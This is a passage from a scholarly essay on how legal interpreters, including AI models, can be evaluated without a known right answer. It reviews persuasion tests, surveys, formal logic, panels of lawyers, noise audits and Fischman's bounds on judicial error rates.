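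The design also makes it hard to compare rules with standards, because the Wyoming and South Dakota laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's favours the parties' home. Judges who think that accidents belong under local law would therefore look obedient in Wyoming and disobedient in South Dakota. Klerman and Spamann recognise the problem. In their 2021 draft they found "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published version they found weak evidence at best.

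GPT-5 may have had an advantage over the judges, because Klerman and Spamann's study had been public for years before OpenAI released the model. If the training data included a discussion of the study, GPT-5 could have learned the expected answers. Arbel and Hoffman took more care to avoid this problem by using recent contracts. Still, the Wyoming rule is so simple that a strong model should be able to apply it without having seen the answers.

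In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had already tried a looser version of this approach with an older model, GPT-4o. They gave it an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. The experimenters varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Judging the results required knowing only that precedent should affect the decision and sympathy shouldn't, not which decision was correct. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not.

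The human judges did the reverse, but accounts differ on how strongly. Arbel and Hoffman report that changing the defendant shifted the rate at which judges upheld the lower court by 45 percentage points, while the precedent, which was weak, had no detectable effect. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, says sympathy influences judges only "at the margins". A 45-point effect is more than marginal, though an estimate based on 31 judges must be imprecise.

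Experiments like these test whether an interpreter applies law that someone else has already found and stated. In the ambulance case, everyone can read the vehicle ban, but people dispute whether it yields to something else. An experimenter could add a sentence to the materials saying that emergency vehicles are exempt, or that the ban has no exceptions. Either sentence would create a correct answer by settling that dispute. Posner noted in the lecture that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges, but it is a separate question whether departing from a rule is a strength.

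### Surveys of ordinary meaning

Some legal disputes seem to depend on what ordinary people mean by a word. One federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. A researcher could ask a few thousand people the same question and use their responses as the answer key.

Tobia's 2020 survey of statutory terms provided an answer key of this kind, and researchers have since used surveys to test language models. In 2024, Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared GPT's predictions with survey answers. In 2025, Johannes Kruse simulated the respondents themselves by giving AI agents different demographic profiles. Arbel and Hoffman report that Kruse accurately reproduced the answers of 2,835 people. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) extended the approach from the meaning of words to a legal standard by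 testing whether models judge reasonableness as lay people had in three published studies.

A single answer from a model is much less reliable. Jonathan Choi asked models and people about disputed categories, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculated from Choi's data that the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1, 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 24.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking one of these models was therefore about as informative as asking one randomly chosen person. The average of 100 people would typically be off by about two points, so a small survey would have been far more accurate than any of the three models.

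The survey is a true criterion for a prediction of what people will say, as court rulings are for forecasts of rulings. But the prediction answers the legal question only under some theories of interpretation. A textualist who thinks that a statute means what its words convey to ordinary readers today can accept the survey. It can't show an originalist what readers understood when the legislature passed the law, or an intentionalist what the lawmakers had in mind. Arbel and Hoffman similarly argue that a survey of other people at another time and place doesn't reveal what the parties to a contract intended.

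In the ambulance case, the answer key depends on which question the researcher asks. If the question is whether an ambulance is a vehicle, almost everyone will say yes, and any interpreter who exempts the ambulance will be wrong according to the key, even though the two sides never disagreed about the word. If the question is whether the driver broke the ordinance, people's answers will combine their understanding of "vehicle" with their views about rescues, fairness and how strictly officials should apply rules. Legal theories differ on whether those views are relevant.

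Even a survey that asks a suitable question and measures the answers precisely doesn't show how large a majority is enough for a fine. If 55% of people say that an electric scooter is a vehicle, the majority answer is that the ban applies. But courts often resolve real doubt about a penalty in the defendant's favour, and a 45% minority is a lot of doubt.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object more broadly to the hope of some judges and scholars that language models can provide objective evidence of what legal texts mean. They argue that finding the ordinary meaning takes many discretionary choices, and that applying a legal term is always partly a judgment about what ought to happen. They also argue that crowdsourced meaning lacks democratic legitimacy. On this view, models that could reproduce the public's understanding of a law would make things worse, because the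 public would then be deciding cases without having been given that authority.

The argument about discretion is persuasive, as the ambulance and the scooter suggest, but the argument about legitimacy is more open to dispute. A textualist could reply that the council enacted the word "vehicle" with its ordinary meaning, so the survey helps discover what the elected body decided. Whether that reply works depends on the theory of interpretation, and so does the survey's authority. The objection is also aimed at courts that would decide cases this way, and it has less force against a researcher who only wants to know how well an interpreter predicts ordinary usage. That researcher needs no democratic mandate, but can't call the result a measure of legal accuracy without answering Pruss and Allen.

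### Statutes written as logic

Once someone has translated a statute into formal logic, a computer can prove what follows from it. Computer scientists have tried this since at least the 1980s, when a team translated the British Nationality Act.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use a logic designed for laws with exceptions. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this is obligatory, forbidden or permitted." When two rules conflict, a ranking determines which prevails. One coder might translate the park ordinance like this:

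1. If X is a vehicle, X is forbidden to enter the park.

Another might add a second rule and rank it above the first:

2. If X is a vehicle on an emergency call, X is permitted to enter the park.

The computer will prove that the first translation forbids the ambulance and that the second permits it. Both proofs are correct, but they don't help to choose between the translations because neither shows whether the second coder found a valid exception or invented one.

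The answer key is only as good as the translation, and expert translations rarely match. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment that Witt and colleagues published in 2024. Three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act, first independently and then separately again after agreeing on a shared list of terms.

| Agreement between coders | Working independently | With a shared list of terms |
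|---|---|---|
| Identical terms | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms with the same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Identical rules | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules with the same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about the law. Two programs can look completely different and give the same results, and one coder may write three rules where another writes one. A better comparison would run each translation on the same set of cases and count how often the answers differ. But the coders were experts working on the same text in the same formal language, and even with a shared list of terms, at best about half their rules corresponded in meaning.

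Horner and colleagues had the same trouble with their answer key. They tested how well language models could translate parts of an Australian telecommunications code by comparing the results with an existing expert translation. The team behind that translation had counted 36 rules in the relevant parts, but Horner and colleagues counted 52. The models with the most full matches matched 36 of the 52.

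Some of the supposed errors were arguably improvements. One provision requires a phone company to explain its internal procedures if a customer is unhappy with the time a complaint is taking or asks for it to be treated as urgent. The expert translation had no rule for the second case, and some models lost marks for including one.

Horner and colleagues conclude that every translation is an interpretation, and that for some legal systems a true "gold standard" may not exist. In those systems, only the courts can give an authoritative reading, and only of provisions that someone has disputed. Horner and colleagues also left the ranking between conflicting rules out of their experiments because it seldom came up in the provisions they used, but a test of whether an interpreter recognises valid exceptions would need that ranking most.

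Logic can be useful for the more limited task of checking whether a conclusion follows from a text alone. In *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, Wang and Gilpin (2026) took statements about real contracts and relabelled them by a strict logical test. Legally trained people had already labelled each statement as following from the contract, contradicting it or neither. Under the strict test, a statement follows only if the contract cannot be true while the statement is false. It contradicts the contract only if the two cannot both be true. Every other statement is neutral.

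A substantial share of the labels changed, mostly from "follows" to "neutral". Suppose a contract requires an employee to keep the company's formulas secret, and the statement is that the employee may not post them on a public website. A lawyer will say that the statement follows from the contract, but under strict logic it follows only if someone adds the premise that posting a formula publicly fails to keep it secret.

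Wang and Gilpin don't regard the lawyers' labels as mistakes, because lawyers are supposed to use background knowledge. But the two answer keys reward different behaviour. When they tested five language models against the strict key, the most common error was to say that a neutral statement followed from the contract. Many of those answers would have been correct by the lawyers' key. The models that did well mostly imitated legal interpretation, including its assumptions.

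Neither answer key would help much with the ambulance case. By the strict test, if the ordinance is the whole of P and an ambulance is a vehicle, then "the driver broke the ordinance" follows. It may no longer follow if P also includes a law giving emergency crews a right of way. Logic doesn't determine which laws belong in P.

Wang and Gilpin propose having the computer find the smallest set of extra premises that would make a neutral statement follow from the contract or contradict it. A lawyer would then judge whether contract law or the context supplies those premises. This is a good way to expose hidden assumptions. For the secret formulas, any lawyer would accept the missing premise at once. For a hard case, the computer would isolate the premise that lawyers disagree about, and the answer would depend on which lawyer judged it.

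## Lawyers' judgment as the answer key

If lawyers disagree about the answer to a hard case, a tester could ask a panel of them and use their verdict as the answer key. An interpreter would then count as good if qualified lawyers thought its answers were good without knowing who had written them. This method can be used even where the law is unsettled, because the panel can grade an answer's reasoning as well as its result.

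The tester has to hide the author's identity because lawyers react to it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students compared documents labelled as written by a human or an AI. Of the participants, 35 preferred the document labelled as human, 7 preferred the one labelled as AI, and 33 preferred neither.

### Volokh's persuasion test

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argued that we should accept an AI judge if its opinions persuade expert evaluators at least as well as human judges' opinions do. No program could write a decent legal brief at the time, so he offered the argument as a thought experiment. His test works like this:

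1. Recruit about ten people who do the job at an ordinary level.
2. Give them and the program the same ten or so tasks, such as cases to decide with written opinions.
3. Show the results to a panel of about ten experts, such as retired judges, without saying which came from the program.
4. Ask the experts which opinions persuade them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human.

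Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railroad worker in American folklore who beat a steam drill. John Henry was exceptional, but the program only has to match the people it would replace. For a seat on the US Supreme Court, those people would be experienced appellate judges.

Volokh thinks that a program able to write persuasive briefs would need little more to become a judge. In the ambulance case, it would write the best opinions it could for upholding and for cancelling the fine, then issue the one it predicted would be more persuasive. At first, the program would draft opinions for a human judge. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts and the program passed the test, the court could let it decide cases itself, much as a law firm stops checking all of an associate's briefs once the associate becomes a partner.

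Volokh tests for persuasion instead of correctness because evaluators disagree about what is correct, and one evaluator may find several positions defensible. Each evaluator can still say whether an opinion persuaded them that its result is legally correct. The tester therefore doesn't need to know the right answer, but the evaluators' views after reading the opinion become the answer key.

Volokh proposes a different test for finding facts. The program and the human judges would watch recorded testimony from cases in which the testers know what happened, perhaps because irrefutable evidence came to light later. The testers would then score them on whether they found the truth. Volokh uses persuasion as the test only where he thinks there is no way to check answers against the truth.

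The panel's verdict also lacks the independence of a parole record, because Volokh's evaluators read an opinion written to persuade them. A tester could have the panel decide each case from the parties' briefs before reading any opinion. But then an opinion that would have rightly changed the panel's mind would be marked wrong.

### Hasday's three paths

Volokh asks whether an AI judge would be good enough to replace a human one. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, asks how anyone could show that it was more accurate. If it were, courts would not have to trade accuracy for lower costs. He describes three ways to make the case:

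| Path | What it requires | Cases it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Everyone concerned accepts that the machine is more accurate | Balls and strikes in baseball, and perhaps very simple legal questions |
| Comparison | The machine does better on a specified measure | Bail decisions, or cases of a kind that higher courts review |
| Process | The machine decides in a way that is more likely to produce correct answers | In principle any case, including hard ones |

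Hasday finds no AI judge in an ordinary legal setting that meets the requirement for consensus. His example of one that does is the robot umpire, a radar system that the top tier of minor league baseball was using when he wrote. Human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, and even people who oppose the robot concede that it is more accurate. Major League Baseball uses it to grade its human umpires.

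But the radar only measures where the ball went. The written strike zone is three-dimensional, so a pitch that just clips the bottom of its front edge is arguably a strike. Human umpires usually call it a ball, which is what players and fans expect. Whether the robot is right to call a strike depends on whether the written rule or the shared practice defines the zone. Better radar can't settle that question, which is much like the dispute over the ambulance.

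Hasday's comparison path needs a measure that people accept. In bail cases, researchers have used what happened to defendants after their release, but he argues that outcomes like these are hard to use in any area of law, including bail. He suggests measuring how well the AI matches appellate judges' decisions, which makes court rulings the answer key again.

The process path has the widest reach because it doesn't require anyone to check individual answers. In one version, the AI would reproduce the decision that a majority of qualified judges would reach. This relies on Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that judges are usually right, even in hard cases. In another, AI appellate judges would deliberate together under conditions designed to produce accurate decisions. Hasday says this argument could succeed if a consensus formed that the process was more accurate than a human judge. The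 process path would then also depend on expert approval, but experts would be approving a procedure instead of individual opinions.

### Sixteen contracts professors

A study of law teaching comes fairly close to Volokh's test. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contracts professors from 14 US law schools who taught from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, with ten on each of four topics: particular cases or statutes, legal doctrines, how the law applied to invented facts, and policy.

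Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, spending no more than about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions at a similar length, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag any answer as harmful to learning.

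| Source of the answer | Win rate, AI against professor | Average rate of harm flags |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 3.4% |
| NotebookLM | 74.8% | 3.6% |
| Professors | 24.7% | 12.1% |

Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, although one did so only 56% of the time. The best professor's answers did about as well as the AI systems'. The rate of harm flags for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

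This is good evidence that, by the professors' standards, the systems wrote better short answers than most professors did in three minutes. Longer answers tended to win, but the AI answers won more often than their length and other measured features of style predicted, so the professors probably also preferred something about the content of the AI answers.

Salinas and colleagues also conclude that the professors shared a professional standard, because they agreed with one another more than a common preference for AI answers required. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study compared agreement with the minimum arithmetically possible, which is lower than the level expected by chance. If two professors each independently chose the AI answer 75% of the time, they would agree in 62.5% of comparisons. The actual figure was about 65% for questions on doctrine and invented facts,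 68% for cases and statutes, and 77% for policy, so only the policy figure is far above chance. Stronger evidence is that professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's if other professors had also rated that colleague highly.

These results don't show how often the answers were correct, because the professors considered accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a student together. A clear answer with a small mistake could beat an accurate but confusing one. Yet the professors who wrote the questions had labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. One is how much a car dealer can recover from a buyer who backs out, and the answer is a sum of money. Salinas and colleagues could have had someone mark the answers to these 24 questions right or wrong, then compared the marks with the professors' preferences.

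The study includes very few hard cases. Only two of the ten questions about invented facts were labeled as having an unclear answer. One asks whether an aunt's promise to pay her nephew a stipend if he quits his part-time job is supported by consideration, the element of exchange that contract law usually requires. Suppose 12 of the 16 professors prefer an answer of yes to an answer of no. They may think yes is right, or only that the answer explains the problem better. Sarath Sanga, one of the study's authors, says in Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* that "two opposing arguments can both be good". If so, a preference for one doesn't show that the other reached the wrong result.

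Professors' time is expensive, so Salinas and colleagues also had a language model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge answers from more systems. Maverick agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked every AI system above the professors' average, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. GPT-4o was a less reliable grader in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), where it graded three models' written answers to a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave them 85, 88 and 90 points, all higher than the official examiners' scores, and its feedback was comparatively superficial. GPT-4o is now an old model, but anyone who replaces the lawyers on a panel with a newer one still has to check it against lawyers.

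### Checklists and preferences

A panel can grade each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria worth points) or compare two answers and pick the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as revising a clause to favour a client.

To compare the methods, the researchers needed answers whose quality they already knew. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by varying its instructions on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. They then tested which method would rank the answers in the intended order.

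| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Rate at which the higher-level answer won | 67% | 54% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparing pairs worked much better and took less than half the time. The 0.91 is high because it pools many judgments. On average, about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. A single lawyer's preference is a much weaker guide, since the lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues in only 66% of comparisons.

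Length may explain much of the lawyers' success at picking the higher-level answer. The higher-level answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues ran 300 more comparisons in which the lower-level answer was the longer one. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. If that share applies to the overall result, the lawyers would have picked the higher-level answer only about 56% of the time without the advantage associated with length. Yang and colleagues note that a more thorough legal answer may have to be longer, so the link with length isn't necessarily a bias.

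The poor result for rubrics may also reflect these particular rubrics more than the method. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, objects that nobody had validated them against graded answers. It adds that Yang and colleagues' instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, which is what rubrics are designed to detect. In the ambulance case, a rubric could award a point for mentioning the law that gives emergency crews a right of way. A reader comparing two elegant opinions might not notice that both had left that law out.

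JudgmentBench also doesn't test whether lawyers can recognise correct interpretations, because none of the six qualities concerns whether the conclusion is right. A deep, precise and nuanced memo can still be wrong about what a contract requires, and a lawyer who preferred it would count as having judged well under Yang and colleagues' design.

### When good writing is cheap

Grimmelmann and colleagues object to persuasion tests, arguing that persuasive text is no longer a sign of sound reasoning. It used to be hard to write a convincing opinion without working through the case, so a reader could infer some careful thought from the text. But a language model can now quickly write a fluent opinion for either side.

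Suppose a program writes one opinion upholding the ambulance driver's fine and another cancelling it. Fifty retired judges read only the first and another fifty read only the second, and 40 in each group find the opinion persuasive. The program has persuaded 80% of its readers, but if the case has one right answer, 40 of the judges have accepted the wrong one.

Volokh anticipates the worry about manipulation and replies that retired judges, who have spent decades resisting trained persuaders, will be good at spotting improper appeals to emotion. They probably will be, but an opinion without emotional appeals can still be wrong. It might give a fair-sounding account of the ordinance's purpose and leave out the best argument against the opinion's conclusion.

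AI systems that judge legal arguments are also sensitive to who wrote them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model configurations then acted as judges, and each read the facts and one argument from each side before deciding.

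Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. If an advocate's skill made no difference, each would win about half the time. They measured persuadability as the distance from that even split. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, it is:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If an advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, so the more successful advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. In the most lopsided pairings, the more successful advocate won 63% to 90% of the time.

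A judge can score low without having firm views. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting was among the hardest to persuade by this measure. But when Suttle and Lillis repeated trials with the order of the two sides reversed, it changed its decision in 58% of them, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5-nano apparently couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

A judge should be persuaded by good arguments but not by polish. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself and gave one version a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. The version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin. This suggests that legal content had some influence on the judges, but it does not show how much of the advocates' success was due to style.

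They also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when chance alone would produce agreement on about 90. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate and neither graduate did, so the AI judges may have been responding to something that these two readers didn't value. Two graduates are a very small panel, but if trained readers agree so little about which arguments are persuasive, two panels of ten could easily reach different verdicts.

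No human judges decided the cases in this study, so it doesn't show that AI judges are easier to sway than human ones. The finding matters less for the AI judge Volokh imagined, because the same program would write the opinions for both outcomes with equal skill. It matters more if an AI judge reads the parties' briefs and one party can afford a much better advocate.

### Opinions under attack

The best reply to these objections is that we assess human judges the same way. A judge publishes reasons, and people with the knowledge and motive to find mistakes go through them. The losing party looks for grounds of appeal, colleagues may dissent, and scholars criticise the result. A judge whose opinions regularly survive this scrutiny earns a good reputation. Nobody has a separate record of which of the judge's interpretations were correct. If persuading informed critics is no evidence of good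 judging, we have little evidence that human judges are good either.

The reply is persuasive, particularly where critics can check something. An opponent can look up a cited precedent and find that it doesn't exist or holds the opposite. They can also point to a statute the opinion overlooked, or show that its reasoning would let delivery vans into the park too. If an AI's opinions survive such attacks as often as human judges' opinions do, that is evidence of competence, and better evidence than a reader's first impression.

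Volokh's test could include this kind of challenge. Before the panel voted on an opinion, an opponent would write the best case against it, and the panel would read both. The 100 retired judges in the earlier example would see the arguments for and against the fine, so an opinion couldn't win just because nobody had answered it. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that the opponent should be as skilled as the author, which may mean using the same program for both. The tester should also put human judges' opinions through the same process, because an AI that faced weaker critics than the judges did would look better than it was.

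Challenge is less useful once the checkable mistakes are gone. Suppose two opinions on the ambulance case both cite real authorities, deal with the relevant statutes and answer the obvious objections. One upholds the fine because the council's words are clear, and the other cancels it because the council's purpose was to protect visitors. If seven of the ten evaluators put a law's purpose ahead of its words and three do the opposite, the opinion cancelling the fine will probably win 7–3, but it will probably lose 3–7 if those proportions are reversed. Since the opinions are the same in both tests, the choice of panel determines which one passes.

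When lawyers' judgment is the answer key, the answers depend partly on which lawyers are chosen. A court that wants a substitute for its present judges might accept this, since its decisions already depend partly on who the judges are. But the answer key wouldn't settle whether interpreters make too many exceptions, because a panel dominated by textualists would tend to say that they do, and one dominated by purposivists that they don't.

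## What can be tested without an answer key

Panels of textualists and purposivists may disagree about whether an interpreter got the ambulance case right, but either can check whether the interpreter gives the same answer twice. A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when someone repeats it or changes irrelevant details. The panels' check tests reliability but not validity, which is whether a method measures what we want it to measure. Formulas are perfectly reliable, and this explains part of their advantage over experts. If reliability explained most of that advantage, the case for formulas might carry over to law without any recorded outcomes.

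### Models of clinicians

A psychologist who is tired or bored may judge the same file differently than they did last week, and this random variation can only make their judgments less accurate. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) proposed removing this variation by working out how much weight an expert seems to give each piece of evidence, then replacing the expert with a formula that uses those weights. Goldberg intended the method for settings with no known outcome to check judgments against, but could test it only on a task that had one.

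In that task, 29 clinical psychologists used personality-test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from 11 test scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas.

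The gain was small because the formulas left out useful patterns in the psychologists' judgments that a weighted sum can't express. By the lens model's equation, this omission lost about 0.05, while removing the inconsistency added about 0.07. A linear formula with weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46, so making the psychologists consistent closed only about a sixth of the gap between them and the best linear formula.

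Consistency also helps only if the expert's weights are roughly right. If the expert treats evidence for an outcome as evidence against it, removing the inconsistency makes the predictions worse.

Goldberg thought it reasonable to assume that if a method works where there are outcomes to check it against, it will also work where there are none. That seems fair for psychologists who judge similar patients elsewhere. We could build the same kind of formula from an official's past rulings on the vehicle ban, and it would be more consistent than the official. But nobody knows how good the official's weights are in hard cases, so we couldn't tell whether the formula was an improvement.

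### Improper linear models

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, called a linear model "proper" if its weights come from fitting it to a criterion. In an improper model, the weights are chosen another way, such as copying them from an expert, making them all equal or drawing them at random. Dawes compared these methods on several tasks, including the four below. The figures are correlations with the criterion.

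| Task | Human judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

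Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task. Surprisingly, these did about as well on average as the models of the judges, or better. The judges' particular weights therefore can't explain why the models succeeded. It was enough to choose sensible variables, count each in the right direction and add them up the same way every time.

Dawes recommended such formulas for cases where nobody can measure the criterion. A graduate school would like to admit the students who will have the most fulfilling careers, but it has no good definition of a fulfilling career and would have to wait 20 years to measure one. It can still be fairly sure that intelligence and past achievement help, so it can add up test scores and grades.

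Dawes and Corrigan randomised only the size of the weights. They fixed the signs beforehand, so that good grades always counted in a student's favour. If they had drawn the signs at random too, the average correlation would have been zero.

In law, people often disagree about whether a consideration counts for or against an interpretation. Suppose the town council has also banned vehicles from the cemetery, and that ordinance expressly exempts ambulances. This might support an exemption in the park, because it shows that the council cares about rescues, or it might count against one, because it shows that the council writes an exemption when it wants one. A textualist may also give the council's purpose no weight. Using a points scale for exceptions would settle these disputes the same way every time, but whoever wrote the scale would first have to decide how to settle them.

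Dawes also describes a decision that had no criterion and still turned out well. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would be better at stopping an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those qualities. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much weight to give each quality, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest score was better at stopping an attacker than the old one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it.

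This bullet was better than the old one on both counts, so people could see it was better without a record of past successes. An interpretation of a statute can be better than its rival in the same way, if it fits the words, the purpose and the surrounding laws better. Textualists and purposivists will then both accept it, but the case was probably easy. In the ambulance case, the words favour one side and the purpose arguably favours the other, so the answer depends on how much weight a judge gives each.

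### Noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish noise from bias. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case, and bias is error that pushes judgments in the same direction.

Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* reproduces the main illustration from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, in which several teams shoot at targets. From the back of a target, we can see the bullet holes but not the bull's-eye. We can tell which teams scattered their shots, but not which of two tight clusters was closer to the centre. Kahneman and his co-authors conclude that we can measure noise without knowing the right answer, even if nobody could ever know it.

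In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony explained how to run a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same problem to many of its people and measures how much their answers differ. An investment firm, for example, wrote up one company's accounts and asked all its analysts to value the company. A town could send 50 officials the same file about an ambulance in the park.

For numerical judgments, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, and analysts' valuations average $110 million with a standard deviation of $20 million. In millions, the bias is 10 and the noise is 20, so the average squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. Someone who doesn't know the company's value can still calculate the 400 and conclude that the average squared error is at least that large. But if all the analysts had said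 $150 million, the noise would be zero but the average squared error would be 2,500.

A review of the book, Prospect's *Signal failure*, points out that the authors themselves say this equation requires a true value and so doesn't apply to evaluative judgments. The reviewer asks how differences between judges' sentences can be noise if there is no correct sentence. This is a good objection to treating all variation among judges as error. But as the reviewer accepts, varied sentences can still be unfair. If two drivers do the same thing in the same park and only one is fined, that driver has a reasonable complaint, even if the law permitted either result.

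### What disagreement proves

If a legal question has one right answer, two officials who answer it differently cannot both be right. Suppose two officials each rule on the same 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30 of them. Exactly one official is wrong on each of those 30, so at least 30 of their 200 rulings are wrong, an average error rate of at least 15%.

They agree on the other 70 questions, and each time they are either both right or both wrong. They could therefore have made anywhere from 0 to 140 more errors. In general, if two interpreters differ in a share d of cases, their average error rate e lies within these limits:

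d/2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − d/2

If d is 30%, the limits are 15% and 85%. If the officials never disagree, the limits are 0% and 100%, so their agreement doesn't show how often they are right.

The lower limit changes if the law leaves some questions open. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, worked out how disagreement, open questions and error constrain one another. Let u be the share of questions to which the law gives no single answer. The officials may have disagreed on these questions without either being wrong, so the lower limit on their average error rate is (d − u)/2, or zero if u is larger than d. A follower of Dworkin, who thinks nearly every question has a right answer, would conclude that the two officials were wrong at least 15% of the time on average. Someone who thinks the law leaves 30 of the 100 questions open could say that neither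 was ever wrong.

Usually we can't observe d directly, because courts seldom have two judges decide the same case separately. We often know only how frequently each judge rules a certain way. Fischman gives the example of Supreme Court Justices Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who voted in the liberal direction 29% and 62% of the time during the 2000–2009 terms. Those rates are consistent with their disagreeing in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. Because they sat on the same cases, we can look up the actual figure, 41%.

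An early draft of Fischman's article applies the method to 2,593 asylum claims that Chinese applicants brought before New York immigration judges in 2003. The court assigned the claims more or less at random, yet one judge ruled for the applicant in 2% of cases and another in 89%. Fischman calculated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree about a claim between 29% and 52% of the time. The minimum error rate then depended on how many of the claims the law left open:

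| Share of claims the law left open | Minimum share of claims decided wrongly |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 84% | 0% |

This is a strong result for a method that doesn't require knowing which applicants deserved asylum. Either many of the decisions were wrong or the law settled very few of the claims. But the judges also had to decide whether applicants were telling the truth about persecution, so the errors could be about facts as well as law.

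Fischman's method doesn't give a comparably useful upper limit on error. He suggests that a researcher could get one by assuming that any answer nearly all judges would give is correct. That assumption fits Hart's theory fairly well and Dworkin's less well, and data on how judges vote could not confirm it.

Reducing disagreement can make a court worse. Fischman imagines two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way, then a third who joins them and decides every case correctly. After the appointment, a third of the decisions are right instead of none, but a noise audit would show a deterioration because the new judge disagrees with both colleagues in every case.

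### Majority votes

A court could reduce noise by asking several judges and following the majority, but by Condorcet's theorem this improves accuracy only if each judge is right more often than not. Suppose nine judges vote independently on yes-or-no questions that each have a right answer:

| | Each judge right 60% of the time | Each judge right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two given judges agree | 52% | 52% |
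| All nine agree | 1% | 1% |
| They split 5–4 | 42% | 42% |
| The majority is right | 73% | 27% |

The first three rows are the only ones we could observe without an answer key, and they must be identical across the columns. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" on every question would change each judge's accuracy from 60% to 40% without changing any votes. We therefore can't use any measure of agreement to determine which column we are in.

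Averaging made the ratings of Goldberg's psychologists more accurate. Their combined ratings correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. But their individual ratings were already somewhat accurate, which we know only from the diagnoses.

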